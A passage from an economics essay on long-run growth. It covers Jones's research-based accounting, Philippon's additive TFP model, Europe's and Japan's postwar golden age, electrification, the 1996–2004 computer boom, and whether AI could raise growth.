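The 0.7 points for research are less certain than they look, because Jones inferred them indirectly. He assumed that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, calculated how much growth the increase in the workforce could explain, and attributed the remainder to a rising research share. If he had assumed a larger response, some of the 0.7 points would shift to workforce growth and the long-run rate would be higher.

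Jones first made a calculation of this kind in 2002, for the years 1953 to 1993. The individual figures are uncertain, but the calculation shows that a level effect can support growth for half a century, and that several overlapping ones can look like a permanent growth rate. In his estimates, level effects produced more than 80 percent of growth since 1950, so growth could slow a great deal even if invention does not falter.

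But the accounts start in 1950, when output per person had already been growing by nearly 2 percent a year for eighty years. In 1870 there was very little organised research and people spent few years in school, so a different mixture of temporary boosts must have produced much the same growth before 1950. The theory doesn't explain why the two growth rates were so similar.

### Great inventions and 100 million times more transistors

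Great inventions may be among those temporary boosts. In his 2026 slides, Jones suggests that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. Each one made new ideas easy to find as the older easy ideas were used up. On this view, growth looks constant because each big invention replaced a fading one, and AI might be the next.

Work on automation gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. This suggests that without new inventions, growth would have been far below 2 percent. It doesn't explain why replacements arrived when they were needed and were roughly the right size to keep growth near 2 percent. The semi-endogenous equation partly explains this, because a run of good luck uses up easy ideas and so slows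 later growth, but in that equation growth moves towards a low long-run rate rather than 2 percent.

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, as Jones notes, but American output per person was only about 2.4 times higher in 2025 than in 1973. Even if computers caused all of that increase, each doubling of the number of transistors would have raised output per person by only about 3 percent.

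One reason is that computers became cheaper as fast as they became more powerful. Information technology has earned less than 5 percent of value added in the American economy since the mid-1980s, according to Jones's slides, despite the widespread use of computers. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to economic growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of income. An input that earns 3 percent of income and grows by 20 percent a year therefore adds 0.6 percentage points. That would be a large part of 2 percent total growth, but far below 20 percent. Jones attributes the small share to weak links, the essential tasks that computers do not speed up.

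The comparison is a reason not to infer economic growth from a technical measure. Computers may still have achieved a lot, since growth might have dropped well below 2 percent after 1973 without them.

### Does productivity grow by addition?

All of the models so far treat steady percentage growth as normal. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that TFP has never grown that way, and that new ideas add to productivity rather than multiply it.

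With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year. That meant growth of 2.45 percent at first, about 1.2 percent once TFP had doubled around forty years later, and less than 1 percent by 2019. Philippon therefore sees what most economists call a productivity slowdown as the same yearly gain measured against a larger total.

Philippon tested this with forecasts. A straight line and an exponential curve fit American TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. When both are extended to 2019, the straight line stays close to actual TFP, while the curve ends far above it. He then repeated the exercise year by year from 1890, using only data available at each date. The exponential model's errors were about a quarter larger than the additive model's for forecasts ten years ahead, and over 40 percent larger for twenty years ahead. The additive model also did better in all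 23 countries for which he had long series.

Even if TFP rises by the same amount each year, output per person rises by a larger amount each year, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to install more capital per worker. These gains still shrink as a percentage of output. Over 130 years of American data, a simple curve with growing yearly gains fits output per person slightly better than constant percentage growth does. A good fit to a straight line on a ratio scale is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay at 2 percent.

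The two models give quite different forecasts. Holding population constant, Philippon calculates that American GDP would double between 2020 and 2060 if TFP kept growing at its average percentage rate. If TFP instead rose by a constant amount each year, GDP would grow by 59 percent over the period, or about 1.2 percent a year.

Over the longer record, however, Philippon finds that the amount added to TFP each year has sometimes increased. In British data it rose at some point between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830. In American data it more than tripled around 1933, which he links to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. On this reading electricity had a permanent effect, because TFP has gained more each year ever since, but that larger gain has been a shrinking percentage of a growing total. The series shows no comparable break for computers.

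Philippon also asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. With exponential growth, he calculates, labour productivity today would be twice as high, which he finds implausible. With additive growth, GDP would be about 15 percent higher. This is a good argument against Romer's model but a weaker one against Jones's, in which an early boom makes later ideas harder to find, so much of the gain fades.

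Economists had mixed views of the paper. In the column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, David Weil of Brown University objected that an invention that makes people 5 percent more productive also gives the next inventor a better laboratory. He saw no reason for the pace of invention to be fixed, since it depends on how hard the science is and how much research people do. Gregory Mankiw of Harvard called the approach "clever" but did not fully endorse it. Philippon accepted that growth would be exponential in a factory where each generation of robots built a better one, but he thought such cases were rare. He compared the past breaks to gear changes in a car and wondered whether AI would be the next gear.

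The breaks are the weakest part of the theory. If it can add one wherever the slope of the data changes, it can fit almost any history. Philippon suggests that a break occurs at random with a probability of 0.5 to 1 percent a year. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the straight line convincing for recent decades but points out that growth over many centuries has sped up. To match that, the breaks would have to become larger or more frequent over time, and nothing in the model makes them do so.

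Others criticised the statistics. In *Report likelihood ratios*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that Philippon did not report how probable the data would be under each model. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* argued that a fair comparison favours exponential growth over longer periods, and that the straight line's recent success has more to do with assumptions about random errors than with growth.

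Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) answer part of this criticism in *Is Growth Additive?* (The first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They start with a 90 percent probability that the exponential model is right, then update it using the probability each model assigned, ten years in advance, to the TFP that was later observed. Data up to about 1960 barely change the odds, but by the end of the sample in 2022, the additive model has almost all of the probability. The result holds when they let the size of random shocks change over time, which weakens the complaint about errors.

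The evidence from other countries is also strong, though slightly less uniform than in 2022. The additive model has smaller ten-year forecast errors in 22 of 23 countries. The paper's text gives Ireland as the exception, but its table shows Greece. The evidence from China, where TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly, is unclear.

Still, both tests compare the additive model with only one alternative, in which TFP grows by a similar percentage each year. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models in which TFP curves upward more gently than that. Charles Jones's account of growth since 1950 is such a model, since it also implies that growth slows as education and the research share level off.

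Constant yearly additions to TFP still leave the rise in research effort unexplained. In the semi-endogenous equation, the additions are constant when φ is zero and research effort is constant. But measured effort rose 23-fold, which should have made the additions 23 times larger if φ were zero and there were no duplication. They stayed about the same after the 1930s, so even a fixed addition to TFP now takes far more research than it once did.

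### A law, a balance or a coincidence?

Growth will not necessarily stay at two percent. None of these theories implies that specific rate, TFP growth has fallen well below its post-war rate, and both Jones and Philippon expect slower growth unless something new arrives.

Electricity and computers did not raise the growth rate for good partly because extra capital brings diminishing returns and successful research makes further research harder. Because of these offsetting effects, individual booms faded and a larger research effort did not make growth faster.

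The 2 percent figure looks more like a coincidence. Growth stayed near that rate after 1950 because research effort, education and employment happened to rise fast enough together to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Firms, governments and families chose those increases for their own reasons, and some have already stopped. Before 1950, other changes offset that difficulty.

Anyone who forecasts 2 percent growth without AI is already assuming that something will replace the boosts now running out. Suppose growth would fall to 1 percent without AI, and AI keeps it at 2 percent. After fifty years, people would be about 64 percent richer than without AI, but income plotted on a ratio scale would still follow a straight line.

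## What made growth so fast from 1950 to 1973?

From 1950 to 1973, output per person grew by about 4 percent a year in Western Europe and 8 percent in Japan. The United States has never grown that fast for so long. Economic historians call these years the golden age, and they are the best precedent for forecasts in which AI raises a rich economy's growth well above 2 percent a year.

The growth rates in the table come from Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001). The last three columns show his estimates of output per person relative to the American level in the same year.

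| | Growth 1913–50, percent a year | Growth 1950–73 | Growth 1973–98 | Level in 1950 (US = 100) | Level in 1973 | Level in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Western Europe | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 48 | 69 | 66 |
| Germany, East and West | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 41 | 72 | 65 |
| Italy | 0.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 37 | 64 | 65 |
| France | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 55 | 79 | 72 |
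| Britain | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 72 | 72 | 68 |
| Japan | 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 20 | 69 | 75 |
| United States | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts reports in *Western Europe's Growth Prospects* (2012) that West Germany alone also grew by 5.0 percent a year up to 1973, and then by 1.9 percent a year up to 1995. Extending the last period to 2007 changes little, with growth from 1973 averaging 1.9 percent a year in Western Europe and the United States and 2.1 percent in Japan. The levels are less certain than the growth rates because they rest on price comparisons for 1990, and Bolt notes that newer and arguably better comparisons exist.

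### Rebuilding after the war

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy attributed the boom to skills that survived the war. Bombing wrecked factories and railways, but workers and engineers kept their knowledge. Each repaired railway line or new machine brought an unusually high return because the people who could use it were already there. On this account, fast growth continues after output regains its pre-war level and stops only when output reaches the level it would have had without the war.

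Most of the economies damaged by the war had regained their pre-war output within five years, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. Rebuilding, in the narrow sense of restoring lost output, was therefore over before most of the golden age.

One test of the wider version extends each country's 1870–1913 growth rate as a straight line on a ratio scale. Western Europe's output per person was 19 percent below its line in 1950 and about 50 percent above it by 1973. The next table splits growth in 1950–73 into the old trend, the return to that trend (spread over all 23 years) and growth beyond it. The parts are continuously compounded rates, so they add up to slightly less than the rates above.

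| | Old trend, points a year | Return to the trend | Growth beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Italy | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| France | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Britain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| United States | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Jánossy's explanation fits Germany well. Germany started 42 percent below its trend line and, at its average growth rate, would have regained it around 1966. The explanation accounts for little of Japan's boom, because Japan needed only three or four years of its actual growth to return to trend. Crafts and Mills reached a similar conclusion in *Europe's Golden Age*, using formal tests on 17 OECD countries. They found that catch-up and reconstruction both contributed, and that Western European incomes, with one exception, ended up above the extended pre-1914 trend.

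A straight trend line may misrepresent Jánossy's view, however. In *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth* (2018), Crafts notes that Jánossy arguably believed the trend could change as countries invested in education and training. If the trend had steepened by 1950, economies had further to go to reach it, and reconstruction could explain more of the fast growth that followed.

Vonyó's *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* finds that reconstruction explains most of the core industrial countries' growth in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the boom ended when reconstruction was complete. Milionis and Vonyó later calculated that without reconstruction, worldwide growth from 1950 to 1975 would have been 40 percent lower, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did World War II boost post-war growth?* (2016). On Maddison's figures, that means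 about 1.8 percent a year instead of 2.9.

That estimate looks high. Portugal stayed out of the Second World War and still grew by 5.7 percent a year. Vonyó attributes such growth on Europe's periphery to structural modernisation, but Sweden and Switzerland, which were also neutral, were already rich and still grew by 3.1 percent a year, about a point faster than in 1913–50. Exports to neighbours that were rebuilding may account for some of this. Germany, Italy and Japan had suffered badly in the war and were also far behind the United States in 1950, so it is hard to separate the effects of reconstruction and catch-up using growth statistics.

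Rebuilding also doesn't happen automatically. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2022-23* covers wars over the last two centuries. In 29 percent of cases, output per person returned within five years to the trend of comparable countries without wars. In almost half, it was still below that trend after 25 years.

### Copying the leader

In 1950 an hour of work in Western Europe produced 44 percent as much as an hour of work in the United States. The American economist Moses Abramovitz saw this gap as an opportunity for faster growth. A carmaker in Turin could adopt production methods in a few years that carmakers in Detroit had taken decades to develop, so its productivity could grow faster than new methods were being invented.

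Abramovitz attached two conditions to catch-up growth. The follower country needs "social capability", meaning the schools, firms and incentives that let people put new methods to use. The technology also has to suit local markets and resources. American mass production relied on a huge market and cheap materials, which Europe, divided by tariffs, had lacked before the war. After 1950 trade opened up, incomes rose, and American methods became profitable in Europe.

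In Western Europe, countries that were poorer in 1950 generally grew faster up to 1973. In Crafts's figures for sixteen countries, income in 1950 alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in growth over the period. Greece, the poorest, grew fastest, at 6.2 percent a year, while Switzerland, the richest, grew at half that rate.

Ireland and Italy show that being behind richer countries was not enough to ensure fast growth. Their average incomes were almost the same in 1950, but Italy grew by 5 percent a year and Ireland by 3, so by 1973 the average Italian was more than 50 percent richer than the average Irish person. Ireland kept highly protectionist policies until 1960. Crafts also counts Britain as an underachiever, and blames bad industrial relations, poor corporate governance and weak competition.

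### How convergence produces fast growth, and why it fades

Take a country with 40 percent of the American level of output per person, roughly where Germany stood in 1950. Measure the gap as the natural logarithm of American output divided by the country's own:

gap = ln(100/40) = 0.92

Suppose the country closes a fixed share b of this gap each year. Its growth rate is then:

growth = American growth + b × gap

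The country at first grows 1.8 percentage points faster than the United States if b is 2 percent, and 3.7 points faster if b is 4 percent. The gap shrinks every year, and the extra growth shrinks in proportion.

| Years from the start | Level (US = 100), b = 2 percent | Extra growth, points | Level (US = 100), b = 4 percent | Extra growth, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.8 | 40 | 3.7 |
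| 10 | 47 | 1.5 | 54 | 2.5 |
| 23 | 56 | 1.2 | 69 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 71 | 0.7 | 88 | 0.5 |

With a convergence rate b of 4 percent, extra growth averages 2.4 percentage points a year over the first 23 years. Added to American growth of about 2.5 percent, that gives roughly 4.9 percent a year, close to what Germany and Italy achieved. The extra growth also fades sooner in a country that converges faster, and by year 50 it is smaller than in the slower country.

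From 1950 to 1973, Western Europe as a whole closed about 3 percent of its gap each year, but the speed varied by country. Italy closed 3.5 percent a year, France 3.9 percent and Germany 4.3 percent, while Britain closed none of its gap.

Japan closed 6.3 percent of its gap with the United States each year, twice the average European rate. It also started much further behind, at 20 percent of the American level. From that starting point, converging at the average European rate would have given Japan growth of about 6 percent a year. Its faster convergence added another two percentage points.

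The formula describes convergence but doesn't explain it, because b combines everything that helped or hindered a country, including how quickly its workers moved into better jobs and how much it invested.

### Leaving the farm

In 1950, a typical European farm worker produced much less than a factory worker. When someone left a farm for a factory, national output rose even if neither the farm nor the factory became more productive. The economic historian Peter Temin argued that the world wars and the Depression had delayed this migration for thirty years and left far too many people in farming.

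Suppose 40 percent of workers farm, and each produces 40 units a year, compared with 100 for each worker elsewhere. Average output is 76 units. If the farm share falls to 17 percent over 23 years, average output rises to about 90, which adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. If farms were so overstaffed that their total output doesn't fall when workers leave, the gain is 1.2 points. Either way, the boost to growth ends once few farmers are left to move.

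This gain counts towards TFP. Drawing on his work with the economic historian Gianni Toniolo, Crafts attributes much of the golden age's TFP growth to reductions in inefficiency, especially the move out of farming. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age*, Kelly (2025) argues that the usual statistics understate this move.

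### Wage bargains and open trade

American machines were expensive. Barry Eichengreen, an economist at Berkeley, argues that firms in much of Europe could afford new equipment because of a bargain between unions and employers. Workers held back their wage demands, and firms invested the resulting higher profits in equipment that made higher wages possible later.

Each side had reason to cheat. Owners could pay themselves dividends instead of investing once workers had accepted low wages, and unions could strike for a larger share of a factory's earnings once owners had built it. National wage agreements, seats for workers on company bodies and new welfare programmes made cheating harder or gave the cheater more to lose.

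The theory fits northern Europe best. Britain and Ireland never reached such a bargain, and both grew slowly. But Italy grew by 5 percent a year without one, thanks to plentiful labour and a cheap currency, so there was more than one way to pay for investment. There is also little evidence that the bargains themselves raised growth, and the test that Crafts cites comes from another master's dissertation.

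The evidence on trade is better. The European Payments Union of 1950, which grew out of the Marshall Plan (the American aid programme), let its members settle their trade accounts jointly instead of country by country. Tariffs then fell within the European Economic Community and beyond it. Crafts cites estimates that lower trade protection had raised European incomes by nearly 20 percent by the mid-1970s, or about 0.7 percentage points a year over 25 years. Spain, which was left out of the Marshall Plan, opened its economy in 1959, and the reform added about one percentage point a year to its growth for the next 15 years.

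### Cheap energy

Oil production in the Middle East grew by 11.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, and Europe and Japan built much of their new industry around oil. The direct saving from cheaper oil was small, though. If a country spends 2 percent of its income on oil and the real price falls by 3 percent a year, the saving adds 0.06 percentage points to its annual growth.

Cheap oil probably helped mainly by making American technology worth copying. Cars, petrochemicals and mechanised farms all used a lot of energy, and American engineers had designed them for a country where energy was cheap. The effect is hard to measure, and Britain could buy the same oil but grew more slowly, so cheap energy looks more like a condition of the boom than one of its main causes.

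### How much each cause explains

Growth accounting separates the contributions of capital, schooling and TFP to growth. This table gives Crafts's figures in percentage points a year. The first number in each cell is for 1960–70 and the second is for 1970–90.

| | Capital per worker | Schooling | TFP | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 2.1, then 0.8 | 0.2, then 0.4 | 2.0, then 0.7 | 4.4, then 1.9 |
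| France | 2.0, then 1.3 | 0.3, then 0.4 | 2.6, then 0.8 | 4.9, then 2.5 |
| Italy | 2.4, then 1.0 | 0.4, then 0.3 | 3.5, then 1.2 | 6.3, then 2.5 |
| Britain | 1.5, then 0.8 | 0.2, then 0.3 | 1.2, then 0.7 | 2.9, then 1.9 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) and capital each contributed roughly half of growth in the 1960s, and schooling contributed very little. But TFP growth includes the effects of new technology, workers moving off farms and the repair of wartime disruption. West Germany's TFP grew by 5.4 percent a year in the 1950s, and Crafts infers that reconstruction may have contributed as much as 3.5 percentage points of that. Capital's contribution also depends partly on technology, because firms invest more when better technology raises the return.

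The causes overlap, so their contributions can't simply be added up. Western Europe grew 2.7 percentage points a year faster than its pre-1914 trend. Returning to the level implied by that trend accounts for 0.9 points and freer trade for perhaps 0.7, though part of the trade opening only undid the barriers of the 1930s and so counts toward both. American technology, the movement of workers out of farming, and investment account for the remaining point or more.

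In *Post-war Growth*, Crafts and Toniolo treat catch-up as central to the period's growth, but not as purely the result of scarce capital earning high returns. Their later survey, *European Economic Growth, 1950-2005*, stresses the incentives that each country's institutions created. That seems right. The gap with the United States determined how much catch-up growth was possible, and institutions largely determined how quickly each country achieved it.

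### Why it ended

Economic historians agree much less about the end of the golden age than about its beginning, as Temin (1997) observes in *The Golden Age of European growth*. The three main explanations for the end are that follower countries had less left to copy, oil became expensive, and innovation slowed in the United States.

Output per hour is the best measure for comparing the slowdowns in Western Europe and the United States. Its annual growth in Western Europe fell from 4.8 percent in 1950–73 to 2.3 percent in 1973–98, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. In the United States it fell from 2.8 to 1.5 percent, a drop of 1.3 points. If a slowdown in American innovation reduces growth by the same amount in countries that copy American technology, it accounts for about half of the European slowdown.

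The other half seems to have arisen because Western Europe had less catching up left to do. It closed 3.3 percent of its gap in output per hour each year before 1973 and 2.9 percent a year afterwards. That is nearly the same rate, but it added less to growth because the gap was smaller.

This leaves little for some of the other proposed causes of the slowdown to explain. Crafts cites estimates that higher direct taxes could have cut European growth by about one percentage point, and describes how the wage bargains broke down in the 1970s as unions became more militant. If these changes had badly damaged productivity, convergence should have slowed sharply. But European unemployment rose from 2.6 percent of the workforce in 1950–73 to nearly 11 percent in 1994–98, and if the least productive workers lost their jobs first, average output per hour would overstate the productivity of the workforce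 as a whole.

After 1973, Western Europe stopped catching up with the United States in output per person. Maddison blames slack labour markets in Europe, but his figures suggest that a change in the United States also played a part. Hours worked per head of population fell in Western Europe both before and after 1973, and they fell faster before. American hours per head also fell before 1973, but afterwards they rose by about 0.5 percent a year.

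Oil prices explain when growth slowed better than they explain why it stayed slow. When OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised prices in 1973–74, inflation was already climbing and the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. Western European inflation averaged 11 percent a year over the next decade, and governments gave up the goal of full employment to bring it down. By 1983 OPEC had lost much of its power and inflation was falling, but growth did not return to 4 percent.

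Convergence alone does not explain Japan's slowdown. At its earlier speed of convergence, Japan would still have grown over two percentage points a year faster than the United States in 1973, but over the next 25 years it averaged only about 0.3 points more. Japan and Western Europe both levelled off at around 70 percent of American output per person. This is consistent with growth theory, in which each country converges on a level set by its own institutions and working hours, and that level may be well below that of the leading economy.

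### Which kind of growth was it?

For the countries catching up with the United States, the golden age was a very large level effect. Their output per person grew rapidly for a generation and then at roughly the American rate. Western Europe's rose from 48 percent of the American level in 1950 to 69 percent in 1973, and was still at 69 percent in 2007. Japan's more than tripled relative to the American level and then held steady.

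An economist in 1965 could easily have mistaken the postwar boom for a permanently higher growth rate, or even for acceleration, since world growth had tripled from one period to the next. A forecast based on either view would have failed within ten years. South Korea, Taiwan and later China repeated the pattern, starting from further behind.

The United States had no leading economy to copy, and its growth rate of 2.5 percent was only about 0.6 percentage points higher than before 1914. About half of that difference came from the economy returning to its old trend.

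The period shows that economies can grow by 4 to 8 percent a year for two decades without breaking down, even at fairly high incomes. By 1973 Western Europe was richer than the United States had been in 1950. However, no economy at the technological frontier grew that fast during the period. Millions of people changed occupation, yet unemployment averaged 2.6 percent in Western Europe and 1.6 percent in Japan. Rapid change was easier to accept because most people who left farming moved to better-paid jobs, which workers displaced by AI may not be able to do.

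### Could AI give the frontier something to catch up with?

Follower countries grew fast because they had a backlog of proven technology they had not yet adopted. A frontier country could develop a similar backlog if AI produced useful methods faster than firms could adopt them. Some of this backlog probably exists already, since many firms have yet to reorganise their work around AI tools they could buy today.

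The convergence formula shows how large the backlog of unused methods would have to be. Here the gap is the logarithm of what the American economy could produce with all available methods, divided by what it does produce. If firms close 3 percent of the gap each year, one extra point of growth requires a backlog that could raise output by 40 percent. Growth of 8 percent, six points above normal, requires one that could multiply output by more than seven. If firms closed the gap at Japan's speed of 6.3 percent a year, a backlog that could multiply output by 2.6 would be enough. The speed of adoption therefore matters about as much as the quality of the technology.

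Firms may adopt AI more slowly than they adopted new technology between 1950 and 1973. A Japanese steelmaker in 1955 could visit an American mill, buy the same equipment and hire people who knew how to run it. It also knew that customers wanted the product. Firms at the technological frontier have no finished example to copy, so they must find out by trial and error which uses of AI are profitable and how to reorganise around them. Some new designs will also need factories, power lines and permits.

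Software costs almost nothing to copy, while every European factory had to buy its own machines. AI might also do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old programs or training staff, which no post-war import could do.

Even a very large backlog of unadopted technology would raise output without permanently raising its growth rate if nothing added to the backlog. The extra growth would be greatest when adoption was unhindered and the gap was widest, and would then fade as it did in Europe. For growth to stay higher, AI would have to keep raising the economy's potential at a faster rate, which American inventors did not do for Europe and Japan.

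## Do technology booms and national growth spurts last?

Since 1900 the United States has had two spells of unusually fast productivity growth that economists credit largely to new technology. The first ran from about 1920 to 1970, as electricity and the internal combustion engine spread, and the second from about 1996 to 2004, with computers and the internet. Productivity growth slowed after each. Many poorer countries have had much faster growth spurts since 1950, and in nearly half of them growth fell below 2 percent a year in the decade afterwards.

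### Why electricity took forty years

The first electric power station opened in 1882. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920 (Rinehart 2026, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*). The switch took until the 1940s to complete.

To explain this delay, the economic historian Paul David drew a parallel in *Computer and Dynamo* between the electric generator and the computer, a parallel he developed in a well-known 1990 article. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors. Many of the first factories to buy electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

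The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and the old ones still had years of use left. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. According to David, factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when power from large utilities became much cheaper.

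In the 1920s manufacturers built many new plants, and total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 5.1 percent a year. David estimated that about half of the speed-up from the previous decade was linked to the spread of electric motors.

Motor vehicles also took decades to affect productivity. The United States had 4,000 of them in 1900 and 26.7 million in 1929. Tractors reached the wheat farms of Kansas and the Dakotas in the 1920s but took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt, because the early models suited only a narrow range of jobs.

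David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that any technology this broad needs new buildings, skills, kinds of firm and regulations before it raises productivity much. Meanwhile, some investment goes into approaches that fail and old equipment loses value, so productivity can grow slowly during the transition. This argument is hard to refute during the transition because its supporters can always say the gains are still to come.

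### The wave of 1920 to 1970

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, describes American TFP growth over the last century as a single large wave. In the figures from his 2016 book, TFP grew by 0.46 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014. By 1970, TFP was about twice as high as it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-1920 rate.

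The wave is less obvious in output per person. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, estimates that output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, but output per person grew by about 2.5 percent a year because people worked fewer hours.

Economists disagree about when the wave began, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count education. If a better-educated worker counts as more labour, schooling accounts for more of the growth in output and TFP for less. Moses Abramovitz and David adjusted for the quality of both labour and capital and found that TFP grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, with no jump around 1920. They found that TFP growth then fell to 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Their estimates therefore show the slowdown that Gordon's do, but not the acceleration before it.

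Gordon attributes the wave to a cluster of inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone and modern chemistry. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) tested this in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* by dividing the economy into 38 sectors. They found that the industries linked to the great inventions produced just under 40 percent of TFP growth from 1899 to 1941. Adding the benefits to other industries could raise the share to 55 percent in the 1930s. Much of the rest came from industries such as construction, farming and food processing.

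The dispute about the Second World War is sharper. Gordon argues that firms learned to produce efficiently by building ships and aircraft quickly, and kept that knowledge after 1945. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, replies that Gordon's evidence depends on the choice of years. Gordon measured growth from 1940 to 1950, but unemployment was still close to 15 percent in 1940. Productivity is low in a slump, so growth measured from 1940 includes a good deal of ordinary recovery.

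| TFP growth, percent a year | 1930s | 1940s |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, calendar decades | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Field, also adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The adjustment in the last row is large and rests on a rule of thumb about unemployment and productivity. Field's evidence from manufacturing is more persuasive. Factories should have learned the most from war production, yet manufacturing TFP was lower in 1948 than in 1941. The sectors that improved most, such as shops, railways and utilities, had lacked investment during the war. Field puts more weight on the roads, bridges and dams built in the 1930s.

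Bakker and colleagues disagree with Field about when growth peaked. They allow more fully for education and find that TFP grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.2 percent from 1960 to 1973. Researchers have variously placed the fastest growth in the 1930s, the 1940s and the 1960s. The end of the wave is much better established than its causes.

### The computer boom of 1996 to 2004

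In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Nine years later productivity growth picked up sharply. The figures below cover the whole American economy and come from Gordon (2015), in *Secular Stagnation*.

| Period | Output per hour, percent a year | TFP, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1996 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
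| 2004–2014 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Computers raised productivity in two main ways. Firms that made computers and chips produced far more computing power from the same labour and capital, which raised TFP in their industry and so in the whole economy. Other firms bought the cheaper machines, which raised their output per hour but not their TFP. If these firms also used computers to reorganise their work, any further gain appears as TFP in their own industries.

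Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh separated these effects in a 2008 study. Output per hour in the private economy grew 1.2 percentage points faster in 1995–2000 than in 1973–95. Using information technology accounted for about 0.6 points of the increase, and producing it accounted for about 0.3. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, using somewhat different data and dates, had attributed about two thirds of the late-1990s pickup to the two together.

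After 2000, investment in computers slumped, and in the 2008 study the contribution of information technology to annual growth fell from 1.6 percentage points to just under 1. Output per hour still grew by 2.5 percent a year up to 2006, partly because TFP grew faster in other industries. This faster TFP growth is consistent with firms learning to use equipment they had already bought, although cost-cutting after the 2001 recession could have had the same effect.

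John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco later showed that productivity growth had slowed before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. Productivity growth slowed most in industries that made computers or used them heavily.

Gordon thinks the boom faded because firms can make a given improvement only once. In 1970 offices employed many clerks to type and retype documents. By 2000 networked computers did much of that work, and office equipment changed little over the next decade. Large retail chains had also finished installing bar-code scanners and reorganising their warehouses. Other measures peaked at about the same time. Manufacturing capacity grew by 6.5 percent a year in 1999–2000 and was shrinking by 2011–12, while the fall in computer prices slowed from 14 percent a year to 1 percent.

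Gordon also blames slower progress in chips, and says that since 2006 the number of transistors on a chip has taken more than four years to double. This is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement in chip density that Bloom and colleagues measured. The account of offices and shops does not depend on the claim about chips, because faster chips add little once every clerk has a fast enough computer.

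### The same boom from inside and outside

In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the country was living through a "perhaps once-in-a-century" change. Many economists were more cautious. In January 2000, four years into the boom, David reported that even the optimists thought it too early to tell whether the change would last.

Output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year in the eight years to 2004, then more slowly over the next decade. If it had kept growing at 2.5 percent, it would have been more than 13 percent higher in 2014 than it was. Yet in 2004 the eight years of growth were consistent with a growth effect, since a technology could plausibly explain them and gains were spreading beyond the computer industry.

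Seen from 2014, the boom raised the level of output per hour but not its long-term growth rate. It left output per hour about 9 percent above the path implied by growth before 1996, and growth then fell to slightly below its old rate.

Forecasters can also assume that a slump will continue. In a 2015 Cato Institute volume, Jorgenson, Ho and Jon Samuels projected that the economy's potential output would grow by 1.75 percent a year from 2012 to 2022, with a range of 1.56 to 2.20 percent. Actual output grew by about 2.3 percent a year, although falling unemployment helped.

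### How often do countries speed up?

Two booms are too few to give reliable odds, so economists have turned to the larger record of other countries. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched it for sudden increases in growth. An episode had to meet three conditions:

- output per person grew by at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years
- this was at least 2 percentage points faster than in the previous eight years
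- output ended above its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries

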